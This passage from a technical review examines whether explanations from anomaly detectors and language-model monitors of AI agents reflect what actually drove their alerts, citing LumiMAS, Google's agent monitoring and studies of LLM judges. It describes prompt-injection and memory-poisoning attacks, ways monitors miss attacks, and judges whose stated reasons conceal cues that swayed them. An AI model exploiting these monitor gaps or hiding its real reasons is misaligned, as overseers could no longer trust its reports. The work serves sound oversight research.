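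The narrator is useful mainly for translating feature names, such as "txn_credit_p7d_p180d_ratio_sum", into plain descriptions, such as a sudden rise in incoming money compared with the account's longer history. A fixed template could write the invoice text above without a language model and would never get a number wrong. Writing phrases for all 280 features would be tedious but possible. The result, though, would probably read like a list of ten unrelated facts.

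To choose a model to write the explanations, the bank tested three open models on 20 alerts about confirmed mules. Independent evaluators scored each text from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written it.

| Measure | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 4.20 | 3.65 | 2.55 |
| Plausibility | 3.50 | 3.35 | 2.75 |
| Completeness | 2.90 | 3.30 | 2.80 |
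| Usefulness for action | 3.35 | 3.35 | 2.60 |
| Seconds per alert | 5.7 | 20.2 | 40.4 |

Factual accuracy is the closest of these measures to faithfulness. It requires the numbers and features in the text to match the narrator's input, including the SHAP values. GPT-OSS-120B scored highest on this measure and was also the fastest, so the bank chose it.

The most common errors were misreading the ratio of incoming to outgoing money and exaggerating SHAP values, occasionally by a factor of ten. A tenfold error would turn 0.34 into 3.4, making a feature that raised the odds by 40 percent appear to have multiplied them by 30. Zhang and colleagues responded with stricter prompts and human review. A program that compared each number in the text with the narrator's input would also catch many such errors and could run on every alert.

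The completeness score measures whether the narrative covers the signals an analyst would expect, especially values above the 90th percentile. A value can be that high and still have little effect on the prediction, as with the unusually large households in the Californian housing data. A narrator could therefore improve its completeness score by listing features that the detector barely used.

A list of ten features may also leave out much of what contributed to the prediction. Across 400 customers, the 15 most important features accounted for only about 46 percent of the total absolute SHAP values. The ten largest values for a given customer may account for a larger or smaller share, so each alert should state that share.

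Two published narratives show how an explanation can cite real features and still be wrong. One mentions that "the entity" has existed for over 32 years and suggests that someone may be misusing established accounts. The detector's most important feature overall is the number of days since the customer's birth, so the 32 years may be the customer's age, which wouldn't show how long the accounts had been open.

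The other narrative cites 97 senders and payments to nine countries, then describes a "relatively low total transaction value" as a further sign of a mule. Yet in the study's analysis of all 400 customers, low activity and low incoming amounts reduced the SHAP values, and therefore the predicted risk. If the same was true for this customer, the narrator presented a point in the customer's favor as a red flag. The prompt makes this mistake likely because it is written to elicit red flags, while some of the ten features may have lowered the score. The researchers seem to have reversed the direction too, since they conclude from the same analysis that inactive accounts are a stronger sign of a mule.

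The paper prints both narratives without their SHAP values, so neither error is certain. Analysts confirmed both customers as mules, which supports the alerts but not the reasons given for them. All 20 alerts in the test were justified, so the test did not cover narratives for false alerts, where a convincing text could do the most harm.

Once the new system was in use, analysts confirmed 89 percent of its alerts, compared with 61 percent under the old rules, while the number of alerts rose from 211 to 302 a month. Confirmed mules therefore rose from about 129 to about 269 a month. This improvement is good evidence for the detector but weaker evidence for the narratives, because the bank introduced both at once and did not compare analysts with and without the narratives. The analysts did report that the narratives took less effort to read than the SHAP charts in earlier versions.

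### A narrator that receives only the log

Solomon and colleagues designed LumiMAS for groups of agents that work on a task together. It logs the start and end of each agent's work, every call to a language model and every use of a tool. One autoencoder processes 35 measurements of each agent's execution, such as duration, number of tokens and tool failures. A second processes the agents' text after a separate model turns each output into 384 numbers. A third combines the compressed versions from the other two. Each autoencoder's reconstruction error is its anomaly score.

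The main tests used five applications, including a trip planner and one that writes Instagram posts. The researchers recorded more than 2,000 normal runs of each application and tested on sets of 200 runs, half of which contained a failure. They compared the autoencoders with GPT-4o, which judged each agent's input and output. The table shows results for the combined autoencoder.

| Failure | F1, autoencoder | F1, GPT-4o | False positives, autoencoder | False positives, GPT-4o |
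|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 0.73 | 0.33 | 12% | 6% |
| Bias | 0.66 | 0.91 | 33% | 11% |
| Hostile instructions in the user's request | 0.80 | 0.75 | 24% | 49% |
| Hostile instructions on a web page | 0.94 | 0.68 | 6% | 87% |
| False information in the agents' database | 0.54 | 0.81 | 65% | 30% |

The autoencoder took an average of 0.057 seconds per run and GPT-4o took 8.4 seconds, but neither was better at everything. The web-page attack lured agents into following one link after another, which greatly changed the execution measurements. False information in the database hardly changed them, and on those runs the text autoencoder did better alone (F1 0.71) than in combination. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its scores are weak evidence about current models.

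When the autoencoder flags a run, two language-model agents write the explanation. The classification agent reads the log and assigns it exactly one of six labels: benign, bias, hallucination, direct prompt injection (hostile instructions in the request), indirect prompt injection (hostile instructions in material the agent retrieves) or memory poisoning (false information in the database). The root-cause agent then reads the log and the classification, names the agent that introduced the problem, and describes how the problem spread.

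Neither prompt includes the reconstruction errors, so the two agents aren't told which measurement or output raised the score. They in effect act as a second monitor that runs after the first, and their text can be faithful only to their own reading of the log.

The classification agent is useful as a second monitor. When it labels an alert "benign", the system drops the alert, and Solomon and colleagues report that this cut the false positive rate by about 60 percent on average. For the combined autoencoder, the rate fell from 28 to 10 percent, averaged over seven types of failure. Recall, the share of failures caught, also fell, from 76 to 68 percent. The agent therefore dismissed about one in nine of the failures that the autoencoder had caught, though the researchers call the decrease in recall slight. In one attack, which exhausts the system with badly formatted output, the autoencoder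 caught all 100 cases and the agent dismissed 17 of them.

The speed advantage also disappears once the explanation is included. With the classification agent, the average time was 6.6 to 12.7 seconds, depending on the failure, about as slow as using GPT-4o as the monitor. An operator could send the bare alert immediately and add the explanation when it is ready.

In another of the study's experiments, the researchers gave the trip planner's agents a new tool for checking the weather without retraining the autoencoder, and the false positive rate rose from 25 to 89 percent. The faithful explanation for most of these alerts would be that the runs no longer resembled the training data. But the log would show ordinary weather checks, with nothing to indicate that the tool was new. A narrator given only the log might correctly label the run benign, but it would need more information, such as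 the list of tools from the normal profile, to tell the operator that the monitor needed retraining.

### Wrong labels and the right agent

The classification agent recognized 95 percent of benign runs and 78 percent of biased ones when it used GPT-4o mini. It mislabeled most runs with hallucinations, indirect prompt injection or memory poisoning, and it often labeled attacks as hallucinations. Solomon and colleagues suggest that attacks and hallucinations look alike in the log because both break the connection between an agent's input and its output.

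In the invoice case, if a mistaken alert led the reviewer to believe that the agent had hallucinated a need for customer records, the reviewer might rewrite the agent's instructions or switch to another model but leave the invoice in the queue. The next agent to open it would encounter the same hidden instruction.

The researchers also tried letting the classification agent write its own labels. The labels were relevant but inconsistent. Similar cases of bias were labeled "Inconsistent Context Interpretation" in one run and "Contextual Ambiguity Anomaly" in another. Labels the agent writes itself can describe a failure that nobody listed in advance, but an operator can't easily count them or attach a standard remedy to each.

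The root-cause agent was better at identifying the responsible agent than the classification labels would suggest. The researchers compared its choices with those of the language-model judges, which also identify a responsible agent because they examine one agent at a time. The root-cause agent was more accurate on attacks and slightly less accurate on bias and hallucination. An attack often spreads from one agent to the next, and that spread is easier to follow in a log of the whole run.

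LumiMAS can identify the right agent but misidentify the type of failure, so its alerts should give separate confidence ratings for each. When a worker has only one agent, such as an invoice processor, naming the agent doesn't help the reviewer, who needs to know which step or document caused the failure.

### What the explanation score measures

Solomon and colleagues scored the explanations with automated rules. An explanation could earn up to four points for identifying the pattern behind the anomaly, three for the quality of its evidence, and three for completeness, which required both a classification and a root cause. The average score was 7.5 out of 10. Three experts then rated a subset on the same dimensions and gave an average of 7.3.

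| Failure | Automated score | Experts' score |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | 8.1 | 6.9 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 7.8 | 7.3 |
| Memory poisoning | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| Hallucination | 7.2 | 7.3 |
| Bias | 6.9 | 7.6 |

The automated rules and the experts gave similar scores on average, but they ranked the types of explanation in nearly opposite order. The rules scored explanations of direct prompt injection highest and those of bias lowest, while the experts scored bias highest and direct prompt injection lowest. These differences are small and may be partly chance, but the similar averages still give little reason to trust the automated score for any particular explanation.

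Explanations of indirect prompt injection earned 3.4 of the 4 points for identifying the pattern, which is also hard to reconcile with the labels, because the classification agent mislabeled most of these runs. The explanations may have earned credit under the rules for describing symptoms, such as an agent that kept opening links, even when the label was wrong. The experts gave 2.9 points. They saw the correct label next to each explanation, which may have made vague descriptions seem more accurate than they would to a reviewer who has only the alert.

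The rules compare each explanation with the fault the researchers put into the run. This is a reasonable way to test whether an explanation describes the event, but it doesn't test whether the explanation identifies what the autoencoder reacted to. Suppose false information in the database made the agents' answers unusually long, and the autoencoder reacted only to their length. An explanation that blamed the false information could earn all four points for the pattern, while one that said the answers were much longer than usual might earn none, even though it gave the actual reason for the alert. So a score of 7.5 suggests that the explanations often describe the failure fairly well, but it doesn't show whether they identify why the alerts fired.

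LumiMAS already computes numbers that could fill this gap. The execution autoencoder's error can be split by agent and by named measurement, and the text autoencoder's error by individual output. The system could give the largest errors to the narrator, which would report them separately from its reading of the log. However, the largest error may not belong to the unusual measurement, as happened with the small autoencoder with tool calls and running time, so Shapley values of the total error would be safer when there is time to compute them. The combined autoencoder would need more work because it reconstructs compressed features that have no names.

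### When one model gives the verdict and the reasons

In the LumiMAS comparison, GPT-4o is a simple example of a language-model monitor. Its prompt contains a list of failures to look for and instructions to write a brief thought, then a label and an explanation of one to three sentences.

In the tests with hostile web pages, this monitor flagged 87 percent of the normal runs, and every alert had to include an explanation. "Normal" meant only that the researchers had not attacked the run, so some of these runs may have contained real mistakes, such as invented product details. But a false positive rate that high suggests that many of the explanations described problems that did not exist.

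False alerts from a statistical detector are easier to dismiss than those from a language-model monitor. If the invoice monitor raises one, the reviewer might see 45 record reads where 20 are usual, and may remember that it is the end of the month. A false alert from a language-model monitor includes a specific accusation, and the reviewer has to read the log to refute it.

A language-model monitor also has no baseline for an agent's normal behavior unless the operator provides one. Without other sessions from the same agent for comparison, it may classify reading 80 customer records as normal. If the prompt includes the agent's usual range, the monitor can cite it, and the reviewer can check that part of the explanation. The rest is reliable only if the model's stated reasons are the ones that produced its verdict, and only experiments on the monitor can show whether they are.

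### Google's layered system

Google's Agent Anomaly Detection first uses lightweight statistical detectors to pick out unusual sessions, then uses a language model to assess and explain them. In *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that the system is in private preview and that its findings include the anomaly's severity, a plain-language explanation of what triggered it, and a recommended response.

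Google Cloud also describes a third layer, which examines individual tool calls, including the history of their parameters. All of this analysis runs outside the agent's workflow, so it does not slow the agent down, but the agent may have finished its harmful actions before the finding appears.

The system needs logs that contain the agent's prompts and responses. If these include the invoice text, the second layer could find the hidden instruction.

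Pogorelec gives the example of an inventory agent with a tool that lists items. A user asks to see 100 items at a time, and the agent calls the tool repeatedly until it has retrieved the whole catalog. The pattern is unusual, but there are no errors or explicit policy violations. A reviewer would want the explanation to include both that the agent made far more calls than normal, which is a reason to select the session, and that someone copied the entire catalog, which is a reason to worry about it.

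In a layered system, "what triggered it" can refer to the first layer's selection of the session or the second layer's verdict on it. The explanation could cover both if the second layer receives the first layer's scores, but the documentation does not specify whether it does. Without those scores, the explanation can faithfully describe only the verdict, and the reviewer will not learn why the session was selected.

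That gap could mislead an operator about what the system will catch. If a hidden instruction targets only one customer's record, the statistical detectors may not flag the session as unusual, so it would never reach the layer that could identify the attack.

The documentation also gives no figures for how often the explanations are correct or how well they match either layer. Google plans to let users describe their own anomalies in ordinary language, combine them with fixed rules, and check their accuracy on past traffic. This check would measure whether the system flags the right sessions. For the fixed rules, the explanation could quote the rule that matched, as the security rules for agents in the first section did, but the language model's explanations would still need a separate test.

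## Testing whether an explanation matches the detector

An operator can test an explanation of an alert without knowing how the detector works, if the detector can score an edited copy of the session. The operator replaces the measurements the explanation cites with normal values and runs the detector again. If those measurements drove the alert, the score should fall more than it does when the operator replaces the same number of randomly chosen measurements.

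### The drop and the retained score

Let s(x) be the session's score and C the set of measurements that the explanation cites. The test gives two numbers:

drop = s(x) − s(x with C set to normal values)

retained score = s(x with everything except C set to normal values)

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, calls the drop comprehensiveness. Its other measure, sufficiency, is the original score minus the retained score, so lower values are better.

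The table shows the test results for two explanations of the invoice alert, using the means as normal values. The random drop is the average drop over all possible choices of the same number of measurements.

| Cited measurements | Drop | Random drop | Retained score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer records | 36 | 13.5 | 36 |
| Tool calls and minutes | 2 | 27 | 2 |

The first explanation passes. Its drop is nearly three times the random one, and the records alone keep the score well above the threshold of 10. The second fails, although the session did have more tool calls and a longer running time than usual. Its average drop would be zero if the test used values from real normal sessions instead of the means. The Shapley values of these two measurements are also zero.

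The random comparison matters because the drop tends to grow with the number of measurements cited. An explanation that listed all four would get the largest possible drop, 54, but so would a random choice of four. Passing the test also doesn't guarantee recourse validity, since replacing the records still leaves a score of 18 and an alert.

The invoice detector's score is a sum, so the drop and the retained score are always equal. With other detectors, they can differ. Suppose the score were the largest squared deviation, and both records and addresses were 6 standard deviations above their means. An explanation that cited only the records would have a retained score of 36 but a drop of zero, because the addresses would still produce a score of 36. If the detector multiplied the two deviations instead, the same explanation would have a retained score of zero and the largest possible drop.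 An operator who ran only one of the tests could misjudge these explanations.

Comparing score drops between alerts also takes some care, because a session that scores 54 can lose far more points than one that scores 12. *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (2026) addresses this by comparing only cases with similar starting scores. Dividing each drop by the starting score is simpler, but the result becomes unstable when that score is small.

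### Why human agreement is not evidence of faithfulness

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a test of faithfulness should not involve asking experts whether an explanation looks right. Asking them is easier, but it measures plausibility. People can't judge whether an explanation reflects a model's reasoning, because if they understood that reasoning, they wouldn't need the explanation. For the same reason, nobody can write a set of correct explanations to compare against.

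Answer keys based on the right answer to the task don't help either, because they record what the model should have relied on, which may differ from what it did rely on. An explanation method has to work for wrong decisions as well as right ones. If a detector raises a false alert over a harmless rise in running time, the faithful explanation cites the running time, but an expert looking for signs of an attack would probably mark that explanation as poor.

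Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation can help users make better decisions without being faithful to the model. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct answers, but the highlights would not show which words the model used.

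DeYoung and colleagues found that the two qualities can diverge in practice. They compared several ways of ranking words by importance for a model that classified movie reviews as positive or negative. One used attention, the weights the network gives to words. They measured how well each ranking agreed with passages people had marked. They also removed the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of words in each ranking and averaged the drops.

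| Ranking | Agreement with people | Average drop | Average loss when only top words remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradients | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Ranking the three real methods by agreement with people reverses their ranking by drop. LIME had a larger drop than attention on all seven of the benchmark's datasets, but attention had higher agreement with people on five of them.

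*NEURON* (2026) reports a similar contrast for a clinical system. Exact SHAP values scored 0.56 on criteria that reflect human needs, and narratives based on them scored 0.81, even though the narratives left out about 6 percent of the total attribution. A hospital might reasonably prefer the narratives, but their higher score isn't evidence that they describe the model better.

Jacovi and Goldberg also advise treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation simplifies what a model does, so critics can nearly always find an input for which it fails. It is more useful to know how faithful a method is for a particular model or kind of input. An operator could, for example, report the test results separately for each type of alert.

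### A detector whose explanations agree with the true defect

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Logical and Structural Anomaly Detection via Calibrated Fusion*, present a detector that inspects photographs of products. It looks for structural defects, such as scratches, and logical ones, such as a bag with too few nuts. Five components each score the image, and the system divides each score by the 99th percentile of that component's scores on normal images. A result above 1 is therefore unusual. The detector combines the five results b₁ to b₅ into

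score = (b₁⁶ + b₂⁶ + b₃⁶ + b₄⁶ + b₅⁶)^(1/6)

The high power lets one strong component dominate. To explain a detection, the system adds up how far the three components on the logical side exceed 1, does the same for the two on the structural side, and reports the side with the larger total.

The reported side matched the true type of defect for 73.8 percent of anomalies, from 52.9 percent for boxes of pushpins to 81.5 percent for breakfast boxes. Li and colleagues conclude from this that the explanations are "largely faithful to the detector's decisions".

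The 73.8 percent figure measures correctness, because explanations are scored against the product's true type of defect. Suppose a pushpin is missing, which is a logical defect, but the detector catches it because a structural component responds to the unusual appearance of the empty compartment. The faithful explanation is "structural", but it would count as an error. "Logical" would count as a success, although the logical components had little to do with the detection. Both perfectly faithful and fairly unfaithful explanations could therefore score 73.8 percent. The scoring rules for LumiMAS have the same limitation, because they compared explanations with the faults that researchers had inserted.

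The removal test would be easy to run here because the system already computes all five component scores. It could disagree with the system's own explanation, which adds up the amounts by which components exceed 1, while the combined score depends on sixth powers. Suppose the three logical components each score 1.4 and the two structural components score 2.0 and 0.9. The logical components exceed 1 by a total of 1.2 and the structural ones by 1.0, so the system reports a logical defect. The combined score is 2.11. If 0.5 is a normal value for every component, resetting the logical components lowers the score only to 2.00, while resetting the structural ones lowers it to 1.68, so the structural evidence mattered more. The paper's figures don't show how often such disagreements happen.

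The system also explains logical defects by reporting a count, such as no labels where there should be two. Its counting component gave different numbers of nuts for two normal bags of screws with identical contents. An explanation that cites a wrong count can still be faithful to the detector, as with the logging fault that counted each customer record four times.

### Testing a log detector's explanations

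In *NLLog*, Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) tested their explanations by rerunning the detector. Their system monitors computer logs, so it is closer to a monitor for software robots than the image detector is. It first uses fixed rules to rewrite each log line as a sentence describing who acted, what happened and how serious it was. For example, a terse supercomputer log line about an "rts panic" becomes "Kernel runtime system encountered a panic and halted execution (fatal)."

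A small language model turns each sentence into 384 numbers. The system averages these over the session, giving more weight to sentences with rare words, and a LightGBM model estimates the probability that the session is anomalous. The process takes about 10 milliseconds per session on an ordinary processor. The F1 score was about 0.97 on BGL, a set of supercomputer logs, and 0.998 on HDFS, a set of logs from a distributed file system.

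The rewriting can affect detection as well as readability. On HDFS, 36 of the 44 types of log line needed specially written wording, and F1 fell to 0.695 without it. On BGL, generic wording worked just as well.

The tree version of SHAP divides each prediction exactly among the 384 numbers. Since these have no meaning for a reviewer, the system passes their contributions on to the sentences:

contribution of sentence i = Σ φₖ × pᵢvᵢₖ / uₖ

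Here φₖ is the SHAP value of number k, vᵢₖ is that number for sentence i, pᵢ is the sentence's share of the total weight, and uₖ is the session's average. (The actual formula adds a tiny constant to uₖ to avoid dividing by zero.)

This second step is not exact. Suppose a session has two equally weighted sentences, with values of 1 and −0.98 for one of the numbers. Their average is 0.01, so the sentences get 50 and −49 times that number's SHAP value, or +5 and −4.9 if the SHAP value is 0.1. These contributions add up to the right total, but neither is a sensible measure of its sentence's effect. Ndichu and colleagues therefore use them only to rank sentences, and the ranking needs to be tested separately.

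They deleted the top-ranked sentences from anomalous sessions and, in a separate test, inserted them. For comparison, they did the same with random sentences and the lowest-ranked ones.

| Measure | BGL | HDFS |
|---|---|---|
| Average drop after deleting top sentences, as a share of the starting probability | 0.552 | 1.000 |
| Advantage of the top sentence over a random one when inserted | 0.029 | 0.072 |
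| 95% confidence interval for that advantage | 0.013–0.046 | 0.066–0.079 |

The top-ranked sentences did better than both controls on both datasets, which is good evidence that the ranking reflects what the detector uses. The BGL drop covers only anomalies the detector caught, because the others started with probabilities near zero.

The top sentence alone has only a small advantage over a random one, so an alert that quoted just that sentence would explain little. The drop of 1.000 on HDFS is less impressive than it looks. The average session there has about 19 lines, and the tests used up to 15 sentences, so the largest deletions would remove most of a typical session. The comparison with random sentences is therefore more informative than the size of the drop.

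The study also shows how a faithful explanation can fail to locate a fault. BGL includes labels for individual anomalous lines. In the unaltered sessions tested, none of these lines ranked in the top five, though at least one was always in the top 15, and the highest-ranked was typically eighth. Ndichu and colleagues explain that anomalies appear as groups of related lines rather than single ones. The reported percentages are all multiples of ten, which suggests a small sample. Even so, a reviewer should treat such a list as evidence about the detector and not assume that the first line shows where the fault began.

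A line's effect can also depend on the lines around it. In the study's examples, a line about deleting a data block slightly lowers the score of a normal HDFS session but contributes the most to the alert in an anomalous one. The researchers have not yet tested faithfulness on their third dataset, a set of security alerts, or measured whether the explanations help analysts.

### When the edited session is unlike anything in the training data

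The main objection to these tests, which also applies to Shapley values, is that replacing measurements can create sessions unlike any in the training data. Anomaly detectors are especially prone to this problem because they are meant to give unfamiliar inputs high scores, so replacing the measurements that really caused an alert could even raise the score.

The small autoencoder from earlier shows how this can happen. Its score is half the squared difference between the standardized number of tool calls and the standardized running time. A session with 36 calls in 12 minutes scores 4.5, above the threshold of 2, because 36 calls normally take 18 minutes.

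| Replaced measurement | New value | Edited session | Score | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running time | Mean | 36 calls in 6 minutes | 18 | −13.5 |
| Tool calls | Mean | 12 calls in 12 minutes | 4.5 | 0 |
| Running time | Usual for 36 calls | 36 calls in 18 minutes | 0 | 4.5 |
| Tool calls | Usual for 12 minutes | 24 calls in 12 minutes | 0 | 4.5 |

If a measurement is replaced with its mean, neither one appears to have raised the score, but if it is replaced with a value that fits the rest of the session, either one accounts for the whole score. The second result is much closer to the truth, because the detector responded to the mismatch between the two measurements.

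Realistic replacement therefore helps, but it requires a model of which values fit together, and the result depends on that model. A realistic replacement can also be impossible if the rest of the session is abnormal. For example, no ordinary number of customer records would make the invoice session's three outside addresses look usual. *Back to the Baseline* (2025), which studied explanations of image classifiers, found that the replacement values that removed information most effectively also made the images unrealistic soonest, and that filling the gaps with generated content did not solve this problem.

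*How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* extends realistic replacement. The method describes each surveillance video as a network of people or objects, their actions and the outcomes, then regenerates the detector's input with part of that description missing. Removing the chains that led to outcomes lowered the accuracy of six detectors by 4.2 to 6.8 points of AUC, on a scale of 100. Removing the same number of random elements changed it by at most 1.5 points. The random removals altered the inputs about as much overall, so the size of the edit doesn't explain the difference. Regenerating the input from the full description lowered accuracy by no more than 0.3 points.

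These results required several extra models and depended on how the researchers trained them. The model that encodes the descriptions was trained to distinguish a full description from one without its outcomes. When the researchers dropped this training goal, relevant and random removals had the same small effect. When they kept it and added a similar goal for the generator, only one of the six detectors still showed a clear advantage for the relevant removals. The generator had begun to create the contrast that the test was supposed to measure. The method measures effects on accuracy over a whole dataset, so it can't check the explanation of a single alert.

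Another way to avoid testing a model on unfamiliar edited inputs is to retrain it. A method called ROAR removes the supposedly important inputs from the training data as well, trains a new model and measures how much worse it performs. But this requires a new model for every fraction of the input removed, and the new model may rely on different evidence. If the number of customer records usually rises with the number of tool calls, a detector retrained without the records might use the calls instead and perform just as well. That would show that the records were replaceable, but the original detector might still have used them.

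Unfamiliar inputs also make cheating possible. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a procedure that detects whether a text is whole or cut up and responds accordingly. The procedure raised the comprehensiveness score of randomly chosen explanations on medical articles from 0.05 to 0.65 without changing the model's F1 of 58.2. Operators buying a monitor should therefore be wary of scores that only the vendor has measured.

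For a monitor with a few dozen measurements, a reasonable compromise is to take replacement values from real normal sessions that resemble the flagged session in the measurements left unchanged. If replacing the cited evidence raises the anomaly score, the operator should check whether the edited session is realistic before concluding that the explanation is wrong.

### Checking a narrator's text claim by claim

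When a language model writes up the attributions, the text needs a separate check. Researchers now use a second language model to extract the numbers and rankings from the text so that a program can check them. He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, extract the rank and value of each feature in a narrative, and whether it raised or lowered the prediction. A program then compares these with the SHAP table.

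The same check works on the invoice alert. Suppose a narrator wrote, "The agent read 80 customer records instead of the usual 20 and ran for 8 minutes instead of 6, probably because someone stole its password."

| Claim or omission | Attribution | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 80 customer records | 36 points | Supported |
| 8 minutes of running time | 1 point | Supported, but minor |
| A stolen password | None | Unsupported |
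| Three outside addresses, not mentioned | 16 points | Omitted cause |

One of the three claims is unsupported, and the text covers 37 of the 54 points, or 69 percent. The narratives in *NEURON* averaged 94 percent on a similar measure of coverage.

A claim is "unsupported" if nothing in the detector's attributions backs it, so even a true claim, such as "It obeyed a hidden instruction", can be unsupported.

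Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, applied this kind of check to decisions about loans, jobs and education. Five language models each explained 100 unfavorable decisions from each of four datasets, using the three features with the largest SHAP values.

| Model | Values correct | Directions correct | Ranks correct | Top three mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
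| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% | 99.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% | 99.9% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% | 99.6% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% | 94.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% | 97.0% |

The narratives rarely omitted a feature, since the prompt named all three. The biggest differences were in the direction of each feature's effect. In 86 percent of direction errors, the narrative presented a feature that had helped the person as a reason for the unfavorable decision. The two small models did this with more than half of the helpful features, compared with 3 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The Singapore bank's narrator may have made the same mistake with its customer's low transaction value.

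Van den Bulck and colleagues also found explanations that gave unsupported causes. GPT-4o mini mentioned students' health almost only when it was poor. In nearly half of these mentions, it claimed that health affected the outcome, although the prompt stated that the prediction didn't use health. An operator can reduce this risk by giving the narrator only facts that the detector used.

The errors found by such checks can be used to revise the explanations. He and Martens started with 100 narratives by an older DeepSeek model, the worst of four batches, and found errors in 30. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 revised them using a list of the features with errors, the number of faulty narratives fell to 6 after one revision and 3 after two. More detailed advice on how to fix each error did not help, leaving 8 or 9 faulty narratives. The same model extracted the claims and rewrote the text, so a separate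 extractor would give a more convincing final count.

Extractors also make mistakes. He and Martens found that their extractor sometimes reported errors in faithful narratives, and they combined the answers of five models to reduce these false reports. Van den Bulck and colleagues checked 100 extractions by hand and found 94 fully correct.

How vague statements are scored can matter even more. Suppose a narrative covers four features, gives a wrong value for one and describes the others only as "high". He and Martens count a missing value as correct, so they would report 75 percent accuracy. Van den Bulck and colleagues leave missing values out, so they would report zero. A report on a narrator should therefore state how often the narrator gives values.

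A narrative can match its attributions and still misdescribe the detector if the attributions are wrong. To check both steps at once, the operator can run the removal test on the measurements that the text cites. For the stolen-password text, replacing the records and minutes gives a drop of 37. A random pair would give 27 on average, and the records and addresses together would give 52.

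## Whether a language-model monitor's stated reasons are its real reasons

A program can check a narrator's text against the detector's attributions, but a language-model monitor produces no attributions. It writes its verdict, "Abnormal", and its reason, "The agent sent customer records to outside addresses", as parts of one text. The reason may have led to the verdict, or the model may have added it because it suits the verdict.

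A language model writes one token at a time, and each token can depend only on the input and the tokens before it. If the monitor gives its verdict before its reasons, the reasons can't have influenced the verdict. They may still be accurate, since the same log entries could have led to both, but nothing guarantees this. In the LumiMAS tests, the brief thought that GPT-4o wrote before its verdict was the only part of its output that could have affected the verdict.

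Reasons that a monitor writes before its verdict may or may not influence that verdict. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a shortcut from the prompt to the answer that bypasses the written reasoning. When the monitor writes "Abnormal", the whole log is still in its input, so it can respond to a detail that its reasoning left out.

Experiments on whether the order of verdict and justification matters have had mixed results. *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) had three models check factual claims and give the verdict either before or after the justification. The order changed each model's accuracy by less than three percentage points. One of the models refines its whole text in parallel, and its verdict settled within the first few steps whichever order the prompt requested. But *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that language models that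 rate other texts became less consistent when they could not explain themselves before the verdict.

*The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) found that language-model judges opened with one verdict and then reasoned their way to the other in up to 5.5 percent of comparisons. In those cases, a system that reads only the first token would report a verdict that the judge's explanation contradicts. It is safer to ask for the reasons first and read the verdict from the end.

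### Adding a cue that should not matter

Researchers can't tell from an explanation what caused the verdict, but they can set up a case in which they know one of the causes. They add a cue that should make no difference, such as a label with the author's age, and keep everything else the same. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) records whether the cue changed the decision and whether the explanation mentioned it. A faithful explanation mentions the cue if and only if it had an effect:

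| | Explanation mentions the cue | Explanation omits the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes | Faithful | Hidden influence |
| Verdict stays the same | False reason | Faithful |

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) reports this experiment on six judges. Each judge chose the better text in 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of stories. The researchers labeled the two texts in a pair as, for example, recent and old, then swapped the labels. They measured how much more often the judge chose the first text when it had the favored label. The judges gave their verdict before their reason.

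| Judge | Labels | Net shift in choices | Reasons that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | Recent or old story | 71 points | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Story by an educated or uneducated author | 74 points | 13% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Recent or old answer | 37 points | 46% |
| Qwen3-235B | Answer by a black or white author | 3 points | 46% |

Claude 3 Haiku's stated reasons gave no hint that dates mattered. Qwen3-235B often mentioned the author's ethnicity, although the labels hardly changed its choices overall. That is a net figure, so changes in opposite directions may have canceled out. Whether a model mentions a cue is therefore weak evidence of whether the cue mattered.

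Language-model judges that classify text as safe or unsafe do work closer to a monitor's. In *Context Over Content* (2026), such judges became more lenient when told in the prompt that their verdicts would have consequences. One of them, DeepSeek-R1, writes out its reasoning before its verdict, but it did not acknowledge the consequences in any of 4,560 judgments.

Some cues have little effect. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) added irrelevant information to requests and found that the accuracy of most safety judges barely changed. The identity of the worker's model is a more worrying cue for operators. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that models rated outputs, including code patches and risky tool use, as more correct and less harmful when the same outputs were presented as their own. A company that runs its agent and its monitor on the same model should test for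 this bias.

### Fixing the evidence before the verdict

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested whether a stricter procedure makes judges less sensitive to cues. Their judges were five small open models that compared summaries of documents, not agent logs. The study used a new set of 1,000 summaries and five conditions:

| Condition | Labels on the two summaries |
|---|---|
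| Blind | None |
| Truth | The source of each summary |
| Flip | The same labels, swapped |
| Placebo | Credible badges that carry no information |
| Reveal-After | Swapped labels, then the true ones after a first verdict |

In most of the experiments, one language model wrote both summaries as paraphrases of each other, but the labels attributed the first to a language model and the second to older summarizing software. Two people compared the summaries for 100 documents. One found no clear winner in 94 cases and the other in 92, so "tie" was usually the right answer.

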